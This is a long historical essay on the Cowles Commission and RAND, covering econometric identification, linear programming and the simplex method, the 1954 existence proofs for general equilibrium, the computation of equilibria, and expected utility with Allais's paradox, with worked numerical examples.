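# The Cowles Commission, RAND and the rise of rational-choice economics

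## The Cowles Commission, its sponsors and its conflict with the Chicago economists

The Cowles Commission for Research in Economics was a small, privately funded research group. It was based in Colorado Springs from 1932 and at the University of Chicago from 1939, then moved to Yale in 1955 as the Cowles Foundation. Its staff did much to make economics mathematical. In January 1949 its director signed a research contract with RAND, a research corporation serving the US Air Force. Historians still argue over how far RAND steered the Commission's work, and Philip Mirowski's *Machine Dreams* (2002) makes the boldest case for its influence.

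An agent chooses rationally if it ranks all the options consistently and takes the best one available. Neoclassical economics explains prices and quantities by such choices by consumers and firms. A general equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply meets demand in all markets at once (a good in excess supply has a price of zero). Few American economists of the 1940s knew enough mathematics to work with general equilibrium. *The Cowles Commission and the Emerging Chicago School* (Dimand and Rivot 2020) reproduces Robert Lucas's recollection that Chicago doctoral students in 1946 still had to petition to take calculus in place of one of their two foreign languages.

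### From Colorado Springs to Chicago

Alfred Cowles 3rd, whose grandfather had helped found the *Chicago Tribune*, sold investment advice from Colorado Springs. After the crash of 1929, he closed his forecasting service and began testing other people's forecasts. Kapuria-Foreman describes the tests in *The Cowles Commission*. Cowles examined the stock picks of 16 financial services and the 20 largest fire insurance companies, and found that luck could account for the best record among them. He also compared the market advice of 24 publications from January 1928 to June 1932 with what chance would produce. The best forecaster did slightly better than chance, and the worst did far worse.

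Harold T. Davis, a mathematician whom Cowles consulted about the computations, pointed him to the Econometric Society, a new association for joining economic theory to mathematics and statistics. When Cowles became its treasurer in April 1932, the society had $21. He offered $12,000 a year, and the offer led to the creation of the journal *Econometrica* and the Commission.

The Commission's work in Colorado was modest. The staff compiled stock indexes and studied time series, and one member worked on climate and tuberculosis. Leading mathematical economists came for month-long summer conferences but did not stay, and from 1937 the Commission had no research director. Kapuria-Foreman reports that the move to Chicago in 1939 has been attributed to the difficulty of finding a research director, to a change in Colorado's tax law, and to the death of Cowles's father, which obliged Cowles to run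 the family's affairs from Chicago. These explanations are compatible, but the father's death in January 1939 best explains the timing, since the Commission had already lacked a director for more than a year.

Chicago had its own reasons to agree. Its only econometrician, Henry Schultz, had just died in a car accident, and Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist then in the economics department, was keen on general equilibrium. Theodore Yntema of the business school became research director, but historians mostly write about the Commission under his successor, Jacob Marschak, who arrived in January 1943.

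Marschak had grown up in Ukraine, served as minister of labour in a short-lived revolutionary government in the Caucasus in 1918, and emigrated first from Bolshevik Russia and then from Nazi Germany. He hired other Europeans, including Tjalling Koopmans from the Netherlands and Trygve Haavelmo from Norway. Leonid Hurwicz, another émigré, was already there. The Americans Lawrence Klein and Kenneth Arrow also joined, and the political scientist Herbert Simon was a consultant. Nine of the staff and consultants from the Chicago years later won the Nobel prize in economics. Most of the group were on the left. Düppe and Weintraub (2013), in *Siting the New Economic Science*, describe a mixture of European socialists and social democrats with American left-liberals. Klein joined the Communist Party while he worked there, and Arrow later recalled having been a socialist with a strong belief in markets.

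### Separating demand from supply

Marschak's programme was econometrics, the statistical estimation of economic relationships. Its central difficulty appears in the simplest market. Suppose an economist has yearly figures for the price *p* and quantity *q* of wheat, and wants to know how strongly buyers respond to price. Write demand as *q* = *a* − *bp* + *u* and supply as *q* = *c* + *dp* + *v*, where *u* and *v* collect the chance influences on buyers and on growers. Each year's figures come from the point where the two lines cross, so every observation lies on both. If *u* and *v* vary independently, with variances σ²ᵤ and σ²ᵥ, a line fitted through the scatter has, in a large sample, the slope

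(*d*σ²ᵤ − *b*σ²ᵥ) / (σ²ᵤ + σ²ᵥ).

This is an average of the supply slope *d* and the demand slope −*b*, weighted by how much each curve shifts. More years of data make the estimate of this average more precise but do not separate the two slopes.

If rainfall shifts supply but not demand, an economist can find the slope of the demand curve. Suppose demand, with chance left out for now, is *q* = 100 − 2*p*. In a wet year supply is *q* = 10 + *p*, and the market settles at a price of 30 and a quantity of 40. In a dry year supply is *q* = −5 + *p*, and the market settles at a price of 35 and a quantity of 30. From the wet year to the dry year, the price rises by 5 and the quantity falls by 10, so the slope of the demand curve is −10/5 = −2. The slope of supply remains unknown. To find it, the economist needs something that shifts only demand, such as buyers' incomes.

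Cowles researchers worked out the general conditions for identifying an equation from data. One necessary but not sufficient condition is that an equation in a system of *G* equations must omit at least *G* − 1 of the system's variables. Haavelmo gave the work a basis in probability theory in 1944. The Commission also developed the limited information maximum likelihood method for estimating equations in a simultaneous system, which avoids the bias that comes from fitting each equation as if it stood alone. Takami (2019), in *The Role of the Cowles Commission and RAND Corporation*, traces the method's later use in models of whole economies, such as those Klein designed.

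Economists cannot learn from the wheat figures alone that rainfall does not affect demand; they have to take that assumption from theory. Koopmans quarrelled over this need for theory with the National Bureau of Economic Research, then the main centre of empirical work on business cycles. In 1946 Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell of the Bureau published *Measuring Business Cycles*, which charted the rise and fall of many economic series without a formal model. Koopmans reviewed it in 1947 under the title "Measurement without Theory". He argued that without theory Burns and Mitchell had no principled way to choose which series to measure. He also argued that nobody could work out the effects of a policy change without equations for the behaviour of consumers and firms, or tell a regularity from an accident without explicit assumptions about probability. He likened the book to the work of Kepler,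 who found regularities in the planets' motions that Newton later explained.

Rutledge Vining replied for the Bureau's side in 1949. He thought Koopmans had mistaken the testing of hypotheses for the whole of science. Hypotheses must first be found, he argued, and refined methods for estimating relations already assumed give little help with that. Vining also doubted that the optimising individual was the right unit for studying business cycles, because cycles might be a property of the aggregate. He pointed out that the Cowles group had not yet shown results that justified its confidence in its theory.

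Koopmans's logic was correct, because the wheat example has no solution without an outside assumption. But his argument shows only that some theory is necessary, and Vining objected that Koopmans had a particular one in mind. The Commission kept its position, and in 1952 it adopted the motto "Theory and Measurement".

### RAND and the contract of January 1949

Koopmans succeeded Marschak as director in July 1948, and the Commission's main interest moved from econometrics to the mathematics of optimisation. The war contributed a good deal to this shift. Koopmans had spent part of it planning shipping routes, while George Dantzig and Marshall Wood worked on similar allocation problems for the Air Force. *Economists at War* (2024), a History of Political Economy supplement edited by Dimand, Rivot and Ariane Dupont-Kieffer, examines more generally how the war changed the content and standing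 of economics.

RAND continued wartime research. It began just after the war as a department of the Douglas Aircraft Company, with Air Force support, and its name is short for "research and development". In 1948 it became an independent non-profit corporation. The Ford Foundation made this possible with an interest-free loan of $1 million and a guarantee on a private bank loan, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation*. RAND's staff worked on weapons systems as well as logic, computing and game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choice), and the corporation paid outside mathematicians and economists to do the same.

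In January 1949 Koopmans signed a contract with RAND entitled "Theory of Resource Allocation". It called for a conference, held that June, on extending wartime planning methods into a general theory of production. Düppe and Weintraub present the contract as a response to the loss of two major sponsors, the Social Science Research Council and the Rockefeller Foundation. But Dimand and Rivot point out that the Rockefeller Foundation did make the Commission a grant in this period, for the study of resource allocation rather than economic fluctuations. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1956* (1956) lists the Cowles Foundation among its grants, so Rockefeller was still a sponsor after the move to Yale. Both civilian and military sponsors therefore seem to have been willing to pay for work on allocation, while the forecasting models had become hard to fund.

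The Commission needed sponsors because its costs had risen. In 1953 the University of Chicago offered Arrow $12,000 a year to direct it, as much as Alfred Cowles had promised in 1932 for the whole enterprise. In his 1951 introduction to the conference papers, Koopmans wrote that military applications were prominent because government agencies had so far supported the study of allocation better than private industry had. He saw nothing in the subject itself that required it to be military.

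### The quarrel with Friedman

Milton Friedman joined the Chicago economics department in 1946 and attended the Commission's seminars, where he was a nuisance. His allies included Theodore Schultz, who chaired the department from 1946 to 1961, and W. Allen Wallis of the business school. They preferred to study one market at a time, as the English economist Alfred Marshall had done. They distrusted general equilibrium theory and Keynesian policy, in which government manages total spending to steady the economy.

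Friedman's main objection was that many models fit the same past data, and he kept asking how to choose among them. Marschak replied that more data would eventually make the choice possible. After Friedman repeatedly hinted that the estimates merely reflected the investigator's prejudices, Koopmans burst out, "But what if the investigator is honest?"

Friedman was more generous in writing than this suggests. Joseph Willits of the Rockefeller Foundation asked for his opinion of the Commission, and he replied in a memorandum that the Foundation filed in May 1948. He did not believe that anyone could yet build a model of the whole economy that forecast well, and he thought the Cowles staff knew too little about particular industries. Yet he wrote that their ideas "should be given a fair trial". He asked that they explain their work in language other economists could follow and say in advance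 what would count as failure.

Carl Christ, a member of the Commission's staff, soon tested Klein's model of the American economy. He revised the model and compared its predictions for 1948 with those of "naïve" models, which project the latest value or the latest change forward. Klein's model made larger errors than the naïve models for about half of the variables. Friedman congratulated the Commission on its objectivity and called it "an act of pure faith" to suppose that such a model could predict the effects of policy.

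One year is a small sample, and the first model of its kind can be improved. But Marschak and Klein had promoted these models as guides to policy, and Friedman had the stronger case on the evidence of 1949. Dimand and Rivot trace his test to Alfred Cowles, who compared forecasters with chance in 1933, although some historians have credited Friedman with inventing it. According to later econometricians whom they cite, the money-demand models that Friedman published with Anna Schwartz in 1982 failed the same kind of test, doing worse than a simple random walk.

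Politics sharpened these disagreements. Friedman wrote in his memoirs that mathematicians "tend to be favorable to central planning", because they expect every problem to have a clear-cut solution. He had some grounds, since Lange had proposed general equilibrium theory as a tool for socialist planners and left Chicago in 1945 to serve Poland's communist government. But Koopmans argued that capitalist economies also contain allocation problems that no market solves, giving the example of routing empty railway cars. He made this argument to the assembled economic and statistical associations in December 1949, and RAND issued it as Koopmans (1949), *Efficient Allocation of Resources*. Friedman's suspicion also fits badly with his treatment of Harry Markowitz, whose dissertation used Cowles methods to help investors spread their risks and had nothing to do with central planning. Markowitz remembered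 Friedman telling him at his examination that the work was not economics.

The disagreement became a contest for control of the department, fought over appointments. In 1946 Marschak wanted to hire both Friedman and Paul Samuelson, the leading young mathematical economist, and expected "a hearty controversy between them" to benefit the university. Frank Knight, Lloyd Mints and Henry Simons, the department's older free-market economists, each ranked Samuelson last of five candidates, and Friedman got the post. Chicago made Samuelson offers in 1947 and 1949, but he declined because he feared that constant argument with Friedman would push him to the left and take time from his research.

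### The move to Yale

The Commission's time at Chicago ended over the choice of a new director. Koopmans was due a sabbatical, Arrow turned the job down, and the Commission approached James Tobin of Yale. The post came with a Chicago professorship, so Tobin asked Schultz whether the department would have wanted him without the Cowles connection. Schultz said no. Tobin declined by telephone, and in the same call Koopmans asked whether Yale might like to have him for his sabbatical year. During that year, 1954–55, Koopmans and his colleagues negotiated the transfer of the whole Commission to Yale.

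The record contradicts Friedman's later explanation that the Commission left because of Alfred Cowles's loyalty to Yale, his old university, and money that Chicago could not match. Cowles had refused an invitation from Yale in 1937, and he stayed in Chicago when the Commission left. Yale's chief financial demand was that Cowles provide an endowment, which is why the Commission became a Foundation. According to another history of the Commission, candidates for the directorship disliked the thought of raising families in Chicago, which may well have contributed to the move. But Schultz's answer to Tobin shows how unwelcome the next director would have been. Friedman wrote "Poor Yale" to Burns in October 1954, when he heard that the rumours of the move were true.

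At Yale, Gérard Debreu completed *Theory of Value* (1959), an austere mathematical treatment of general equilibrium, and Tobin developed a theory of how people divide their wealth between money and other assets. The Foundation largely left large forecasting models to others, including Klein, and resumed building them only decades later.

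## Activity analysis and the proof of general equilibrium

### A wartime shipping problem

In 1942 Koopmans took a job in Washington as a statistician for the British Merchant Shipping Mission. Scarf's *Tjalling Charles Koopmans* (1995) describes the work as routine, and it left Koopmans time to study the cost of moving cargo. He wanted to know how much an extra ton on one route costs once the planner has adjusted all the other routes to make room for it.

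Suppose ports A and B hold 30 and 20 tons of the same cargo, and ports X and Y need 25 tons each. Shipping one ton costs:

| | to X | to Y |
|---|---|---|
| from A | 2 | 4 |
| from B | 3 | 1 |

The cheapest plan ships 25 tons from A to X, 5 from A to Y and 20 from B to Y, at a total cost of 25×2 + 5×4 + 20×1 = 90. The plan can be checked by sending a ton along the unused route, from B to X. That ton replaces one from A to X and one from B to Y, so A must send one more ton to Y, and the total cost rises by 3 − 2 − 1 + 4 = 4. Koopmans's 1942 memorandum worked out chains of adjustment like this one. This example has only one chain to try, but a network of hundreds of ports has far too many.

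By the end of 1946 he had a better test. In this test, each port has a price for the cargo, and a merchant buys at the origin, pays the freight and sells at the destination. Suppose the prices are 0 at A, 3 at B, 2 at X and 4 at Y. The merchant then breaks even on all three routes in use and loses 4 on each ton from B to X (2 − 3 − 3 = −4). Since no route makes a profit, the freight on every ton is at least the rise in price between its two ports. Any plan that meets the requirements must therefore cost at least the value of the deliveries minus the value of the supplies, which is 25×2 + 25×4 − 30×0 − 20×3 = 90. The plan above costs exactly 90, so we know it is optimal without comparing it with the alternatives.

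The prices also measure what the cargo is worth in each place. If one of A's tons had started at B, the cheapest plan would cost 87, which is 3 less, the difference between the prices at A and B. No market set these prices. Koopmans argued in *Optimum utilization of the transportation system* that competition in transport is too imperfect for market prices to reflect marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), so somebody has to calculate it.

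### From ships to production

The shipping problem is a case of linear programming, finding the largest or smallest value of a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Koopmans soon extended his price test to production in general. He described production as a list of activities, each of which turns fixed quantities of some goods into fixed quantities of others and can run at any level from zero upwards. Each activity is a column of a matrix *A*, with inputs negative and outputs positive. If *x* lists the levels of the activities, the economy's net output is *y* = *Ax*, with *x* ≥ 0.

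Primary goods, such as land and labour, come in limited amounts. Final goods are those people want for their own sake, and the rest are intermediate goods, which the economy uses up in production. A plan is efficient if no other feasible plan yields more of one final good without yielding less of another. Koopmans showed that a feasible plan is efficient exactly when there are prices at which every activity in use earns zero profit and no activity earns a positive one. Final goods must have positive prices. Primary goods cannot have negative prices, and a primary good that is not fully used has a price of zero. An intermediate good can have a negative price if it is a waste product that is costly to remove.

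One half of the proof repeats the shipping argument. If no activity makes a profit, the final goods from any plan are worth no more than the primary goods it uses, and so no more than all the primary goods available. The plan being tested reaches that maximum, because its activities break even and any primary goods it leaves unused have a price of zero. A plan with more of one final good and no less of any other would exceed the maximum, which is impossible. The other half uses the geometry of convex sets (sets that contain the straight line between any two of their points) to show that every efficient plan has such prices. The feasible outputs form a convex set with flat faces, an efficient plan lies on its boundary, and the slope of a plane touching the set there gives the prices.

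A farm shows what the theorem adds to economics. Suppose it can grow a ton of wheat with 1 acre and 3 weeks of labour, or with 2 acres and 1 week, and has 100 acres and 150 weeks. Its largest harvest is 70 tons, 40 grown by the labour-heavy method and 30 by the land-heavy one. If a ton of wheat is worth 1, both methods break even when an acre is worth 0.4 and a week of labour 0.2. An extra acre by itself produces nothing within either method, but it raises the harvest by 0.4 tons because the farmer can shift some production to the land-heavy method. Older theory assumed that managers knew their marginal costs, whereas Koopmans derived marginal values from the kind of data engineers have.

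This simplicity depended on excluding increasing returns, where doubling all the inputs more than doubles the output, and machines that come only in whole units. In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) called increasing returns the theory's "most conspicuous limitation". He added that increasing returns also undermine competition, so market theory has the same gap.

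### The simplex method

In 1946 Dantzig was mathematical adviser to the Air Force comptroller and was looking for an academic post. In *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* (1981), he recalls that colleagues tried to keep him by challenging him to mechanise the planning of deployment, training and supply. He started from Harvard economist Wassily Leontief's input-output model, which has one process for each good, and added alternative processes. At first his model had no stated goal, and officers narrowed the choice of plans by issuing ground rules. Nobody could compare all the possibilities, since even assigning 70 men to 70 jobs allows more than 10¹⁰⁰ arrangements.

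By mid-1947 George Dantzig had replaced the ground rules with a linear function to minimise. He visited Koopmans in Chicago that June, expecting economists to have a method for solving such problems. They had none, so he devised the simplex method over the summer.

On the farm, the procedure starts with a simple feasible plan, such as using only the labour-heavy method. Labour runs out at 50 tons, leaving 50 acres idle. The procedure then finds prices at which the activity in use breaks even and idle land is free, which makes a week of labour worth 1/3. At these prices, a ton grown by the land-heavy method uses labour worth 1/3, so it makes a profit of 2/3. The procedure expands that method, cutting back the other to release labour, until a resource runs out. Here the idle land runs out when the land-heavy method reaches 30 tons and the labour-heavy method has fallen to 40, which raises the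 harvest from 50 to 70 tons. The new prices are 0.4 for a week of labour and 0.2 for an acre of land. No activity makes a profit at these prices, so the plan is optimal and the procedure stops. Larger problems require many repetitions of the same steps.

The feasible plans form a polyhedron, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner. Dantzig (1987), in *Origins of the Simplex Method*, writes that he first rejected this idea because it looked hopelessly slow. He returned to it after a different geometrical picture suggested that the number of steps would usually be about the same as the number of constraints. The National Bureau of Standards tested the method on the problem of finding the cheapest adequate diet, and it has worked well in practice ever since.

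In early October 1947 Dantzig took the problem to John von Neumann in Princeton. Von Neumann lost patience with the explanation, then lectured him for an hour and a half on the theory of linear programs, which he had guessed was equivalent to part of his own game theory. Dantzig learned about duality that day. Every linear program is paired with a second one, its dual, in which the unknowns are prices. In the dual of the shipping problem, prices are chosen to maximize the value of deliveries minus the value of supplies, on the condition that no route earns a profit. The two programs have the same optimal value, which is 90 in this example.

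The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had found much of this eight years earlier. His 68-page booklet of 1939 contained the production model, several industrial applications, the associated prices and an outline of how to calculate them. Soviet planners neglected it, and Western economists learned of it only around 1960. Kantorovich and Koopmans shared the 1975 Nobel prize. Koopmans was so distressed at Dantzig's exclusion that he gave a third of his prize money to endow a fellowship in Dantzig's honour. Kantorovich's work is good evidence that the central idea needed neither the US Air Force nor an electronic computer. Large problems were harder to solve without computers, which Dantzig credited with making linear programming practical.

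### The 1949 conference and the planning debate

The conference that Koopmans had promised RAND took place in Chicago on 20–24 June 1949, with 34 papers and about 50 participants. Düppe and Weintraub describe a mixture of Cowles economists, Princeton mathematicians and Air Force planners who shared an enthusiasm for the new techniques and hardly discussed what they meant for economics. An exception was Oskar Morgenstern, von Neumann's co-author on game theory, who gave a three-page warning that the data behind the models were inaccurate. Applications lagged behind theory. In a review of the published volume, *Activity Analysis of Production and Allocation*, Barna (1954) found the applied chapters disappointing because they mostly dealt with the theory of application.

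Contact with real problems did improve the mathematics. Dantzig's proof that the simplex method always finishes assumed that no activity in the current plan ever has a level of exactly zero. Koopmans, who was editing the volume, asked him to prove the result without this assumption. Dantzig had thought zero levels wildly improbable, but they turned up in every practical problem his Air Force branch tested.

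The idea of prices without markets also reopened an old political argument. Enrico Barone had shown in 1908 that an efficient planned economy must satisfy the same equations as a competitive one. Ludwig von Mises later denied that a socialist state could calculate rationally, since it would have no market prices for machines and materials. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins argued that no central office could do the necessary calculations. Lange and Abba Lerner answered that it would not have to, because plant managers could respond to a common set of prices by producing at the lowest cost and adjusting output until marginal cost equalled price.

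Koopmans pointed out that Air Force planners had gone back to the method everyone since Barone had abandoned. They collected the technical data in one place, calculated a programme and issued orders. They had no market to use instead, and they expected computers to do the arithmetic. Koopmans also proposed a decentralised scheme, in which the manager of each activity contracts it if it makes a loss, holds it steady if it breaks even and expands it if it makes a profit, bidding up input prices if necessary. He claimed only that these rules would keep an economy efficient once it was efficient, and he had no proof that they would make it efficient in the first place.

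In his Nobel lecture Koopmans called this approach "pre-institutional". He started from technology and a goal, worked out what efficiency required, and only then asked whether a market, a ministry or a firm's head office could achieve it. Such neutrality was prudent in the America of 1950, when an interest in planning could end a career. Koopmans left two talks on the Soviet economy out of the conference volume, but he kept Mises and Lange in the introduction even though Samuelson had suggested dropping them. In March 1950 he wrote to Samuelson that he preferred the term "efficiency prices" to "shadow prices", but worried that even "price" suggested a market. Düppe and Weintraub attribute this hesitation to the political climate. Their explanation is compatible with the conceptual reason Koopmans gave in the letter, that one must assume efficiency before one can define the prices.

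Kantorovich also had to be careful with the word "price", and called his prices "objectively determined valuations". According to the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1975 prize, he belonged to a school of Soviet economists who held that planners could successfully delegate production decisions to managers only with a rational system of prices, including a single interest rate.

Koopmans was right that the mathematics is neutral, but it does not resolve Hayek's objection. By 1945 Hayek was mainly arguing that knowledge of production is scattered among people who cannot pass all of it to a central office. A planner needs the input and output figures for every activity to calculate efficiency prices, and Koopmans's theorem takes those figures as given.

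### Proving that an equilibrium exists

Efficiency prices correspond to a plan that somebody has already found. In a market economy, consumers and firms choose separately, and it is not obvious that any prices make their choices compatible. Léon Walras, who formulated general equilibrium in the 1870s, relied on having as many equations as unknowns, but this does not guarantee a solution. For example, *x*² = −1 is one equation in one unknown, and no real number solves it. In Vienna in the 1930s, Abraham Wald proved that an equilibrium exists in special cases, allowing for goods so plentiful that they are free.

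In the same decade, von Neumann contributed the technique of proof by fixed-point theorem. He used it to show that an economy in which all goods grow at a common rate has a maximum growth rate, and that there are prices at which no process returns more than that rate. Düppe and Weintraub trace the revival of general equilibrium at Cowles directly to the rediscovery of his paper.

A simplified proof shows what such a theorem does. Only relative prices matter, so scale the prices to add up to 1. Let *zᵢ* be the excess demand for good *i*, meaning demand minus supply, and suppose it changes continuously with prices. Because people spend exactly what they receive, the total value of excess demand, Σ*pᵢzᵢ*, is always zero. This is Walras's law. Now define a rule that raises the price of every good in excess demand and rescales the result:

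*pᵢ*′ = (*pᵢ* + max(0, *zᵢ*)) / (1 + Σⱼ max(0, *zⱼ*)).

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. With two goods, a single number between 0 and 1 describes the prices, and the rule's graph is an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side. The curve must meet the diagonal, where the new prices equal the old ones. At the unchanged prices, *pᵢ* Σⱼ max(0, *zⱼ*) = max(0, *zᵢ*) for every good. Multiplying each equation by *zᵢ* and adding them up gives zero on the left, by Walras's law, and the sum of the squares of all positive excess demands on the right. Each square must therefore be zero, so no good is in excess demand. Walras's law then implies that any good in excess supply has a price of zero, so the prices are an equilibrium.

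Arrow circulated a proof at Cowles in the autumn of 1951. Koopmans passed it to Debreu, who was working on the same problem, and the two combined their efforts by letter. Lionel McKenzie of Duke University, who had spent a year in Chicago attending lectures by Marschak and Koopmans, published first. Both proofs appeared in *Econometrica* in 1954. Takami notes that all three men later called the 1949 conference crucial to their work.

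Arrow and Debreu assumed that consumers have consistent and continuous preferences, like mixtures at least as well as extremes, and always want more of something. They also assumed that each consumer starts with some of every good, and so has an income whatever the prices. Firms cannot produce something from nothing and do not have increasing returns. Everybody takes prices as given, and there is a market for every good, counting wheat next year as a different good from wheat today. McKenzie described production as a set of activities with constant returns, as Koopmans had, and took consumers' demand functions as given.

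The assumption that there are no increasing returns matters because increasing returns can make supply jump. A firm with large fixed costs may produce nothing at one price and a lot at a slightly higher one, while demand lies somewhere between the two amounts. Constant returns cause a milder difficulty, since an activity that breaks even can run at any level. The 1954 proofs therefore used extensions of Brouwer's theorem, such as Shizuo Kakutani's, that allow a range of responses to the same prices.

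### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that the theory is consistent. It does not prove that the equilibrium is unique, and an economy can have several, with different people better off in each. It also does not prove that an economy out of equilibrium will move towards one. The proof uses a rule that raises the price of whatever is scarce, as a market might, but only in order to apply Brouwer's theorem.

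Herbert Scarf showed in 1960 that price adjustment can fail to reach equilibrium. His example has three goods and three consumers. The first consumer owns one unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts. The second owns good 2 and wants 2 and 3, and the third owns good 3 and wants 3 and 1. The only equilibrium has equal prices. If each price changes at a rate equal to the excess demand for its good, the sum of the squares of the prices and their product both stay constant. Prices that start away from equilibrium therefore circle around it forever. Arrow, Hurwicz and Henry Block had proved in 1959 that prices do converge if a rise in one price always increases the demand for every other good. That condition rules out goods that people use together, such as cars and petrol.

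In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that Scarf's example was not exceptional. Unless prices are close to zero, rational choice by individuals puts almost no restriction on the market's excess demand beyond continuity, Walras's law and the irrelevance of the overall price level. This seriously weakened the programme, because uniqueness and stability need further assumptions about what people want and own.

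### Computing an equilibrium

Brouwer's theorem gives no way to find the prices it guarantees. Scarf, by then at the Cowles Foundation at Yale, published a method in 1967. In a version for three goods, the possible price lists form a triangle, which the computer cuts into many small ones. It labels each corner of the small triangles with a good that has a positive price and is not in excess demand. Walras's law ensures that there is one. A small triangle whose corners carry all three labels contains prices at which every market nearly clears. To find one, the computer starts at the boundary and enters a small triangle through an edge labelled 1 and 2. If the third corner has label 3, the search is over. Otherwise the triangle has exactly one other edge labelled 1 and 2, and the computer crosses it into the next triangle. The path can never return to a triangle it has visited, so it must end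 at one with all three labels. Economists have since used computable general equilibrium models to study taxes and trade.

The path can be extremely long, however. In 1994 the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou defined a class of problems, PPAD, whose solutions exist by this kind of path argument. Later researchers proved that a fast method for computing market equilibria would yield a fast method for every problem in PPAD, even if it worked only for markets where consumers want goods in fixed proportions. Equilibria are easy to compute in some special cases, including markets where each consumer is willing to substitute one good for another at a constant rate.

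Linear programs are much easier. Leonid Khachiyan showed in the late 1970s that they can be solved in time polynomial in the length of the input. It remained unclear whether a polynomial bound on the number of arithmetic operations could depend only on the number of variables and constraints, however large the figures in the problem. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (Natura, 2026) came close in February. It proved that short routes to the optimum exist if each step may cut across the polyhedron, but it gave no algorithm for finding them. In November an internal model at the AI company OpenAI produced an algorithm that achieves such a bound.

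The same model settled an old question about the simplex method. Warren Hirsch conjectured in 1957 that on a polyhedron with *n* faces in *d* dimensions, one can walk between any two corners along at most *n* − *d* edges. Francisco Santos refuted this in 2010 with a polyhedron that needs about 5% more (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*), but whether some polynomial bound holds remained open. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that none does. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) dates the proof to 24 November. On some polyhedra, therefore, the simplex method may need a long walk even with the best possible choice of edges. This is unlikely to affect everyday use, since Dantzig attributed the method's speed to special features of practical problems, above all that each activity involves only a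 few goods.

Neither result makes the hard market equilibria easier to compute, because linear programs could already be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty of computing equilibrium matters to both sides of the planning debate. Hayek doubted that a central office could do the calculation, but the computer scientist Kamal Jain has remarked that if a laptop cannot find the equilibrium, neither can the market. The hardness results concern worst cases, and real economies may be easier. Even so, an economist who assumes that markets reach equilibrium needs a reason to think they can do so in a reasonable time, and the theorems of 1954 do not provide one.

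## Rational choice by persons, groups and teams, and Simon's objection

The equilibrium proofs of 1954 assume that consumers can rank everything on offer and pick the best. Cowles economists also worked out what consistent choice requires of a person facing uncertainty, of a society, and of a team whose members have different information. Simon, who attended their seminars, doubted that real people could choose this way.

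### Expected utility and Allais's paradox

A farmer who chooses a crop is choosing what Marschak called a prospect, a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had proved in 1947 that someone whose choices between prospects obey a few axioms acts as if maximising expected utility, the sum of the utilities of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Marschak (1950) derived the same rule from four postulates in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility*.

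The first assumption is that the agent can rank all prospects consistently. The second is that the ranking has no jumps: if P is better than Q, and Q is better than R, then some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q. The third is that, among the prospects that leave every outcome possible, the agent prefers at least one to another. The fourth is that if P and Q are equally good, then a 20% chance of R and an 80% chance of P is as good as a 20% chance of R and an 80% chance of Q, and the same holds for any other percentages.

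To see how the rule follows, suppose the harvest can be poor, fair or good. By the second postulate, a fair harvest for certain is exactly as good as some chance of a good harvest, with a poor one otherwise. Say that chance is 70%, and give the three harvests utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1. Take a crop with a 30% chance of a poor harvest, a 50% chance of a fair one and a 20% chance of a good one. By the fourth postulate, we can replace the fair harvest with its equivalent, a 70% chance of a good one. The crop is then as good as a 0.5×0.7 + 0.2 = 55% chance of a good harvest, and its expected utility is 0.55. Every crop can be reduced to a single number in this way, and the farmer prefers the crop with the highest number.

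These numbers represent more than a ranking of outcomes. In *Why "Should" Statisticians and Businessmen Maximize "Moral Expectation"?*, Marschak (1951) considers a bet with equal chances of winning or losing a dollar. If losing, not betting and winning have utilities of −2, 0 and 1, the bet has an expected utility of −½ and a reasonable man declines it. If the utilities are −1, 0 and 2, the expected utility is ½ and he accepts, although he ranks the three outcomes in the same order. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature.

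Economists now call the fourth postulate independence, and most of the controversy is about it. An obvious objection is that some goods go together. A person who likes a country house and a city house equally may prefer the country house once he has a car, because a car is more useful there. Marschak replied that this objection confuses "and" with "or". He imagined two urns in which 20% of the tickets say "car". The rest say "country house" in one urn and "city house" in the other. Nobody who draws a car gets a house with it, so the car gives no reason to prefer either urn.

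The French economist Maurice Allais found a harder case, which he presented at a conference in Paris in 1952. The statistician Leonard Savage later set it out as a lottery with 100 tickets. With Allais's prizes, in millions of francs, it looks like this:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Option B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Option C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
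| Option D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, preferring A to B means that 0.11 × *u*(100) is greater than 0.10 × *u*(500), and preferring D to C means that it is smaller. No utilities satisfy both conditions. The table shows why independence applies, since A and B differ only on the first eleven tickets, where A is identical to C and B is identical to D.

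Allais thought these preferences sensible. A 1% risk of getting nothing spoils the certainty of a fortune, but it hardly matters to someone who will probably get nothing anyway. Savage had made the same choices when Allais first put the question to him. After studying the tickets, he decided he had made a mistake and changed his mind.

Such cases did not trouble Marschak, who had already explained that he offered the postulates as advice. People who add the length and width of a room to find its area get the wrong answer, but they do not refute the rule for areas. There is also a good argument for taking the advice. Suppose someone prefers A and D, and then learns that the winning ticket is among the first eleven. Both problems are now the same choice, between 100 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of 500 million. Whichever he prefers, he will want to change one of his original choices.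 Allais's defenders reject the argument's assumption that prizes he can no longer win should not affect him.

The comparison with arithmetic is too strong, though. People who add the sides of a room to find its area accept their mistake when someone shows them the floor tiles. But the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that most people who violated independence kept doing so after reading the argument for it. Treating the axioms as advice also doesn't justify using them to describe behaviour, as Friedman and Savage did in 1948 to explain why the same people gamble and buy insurance.

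### Arrow's theorem

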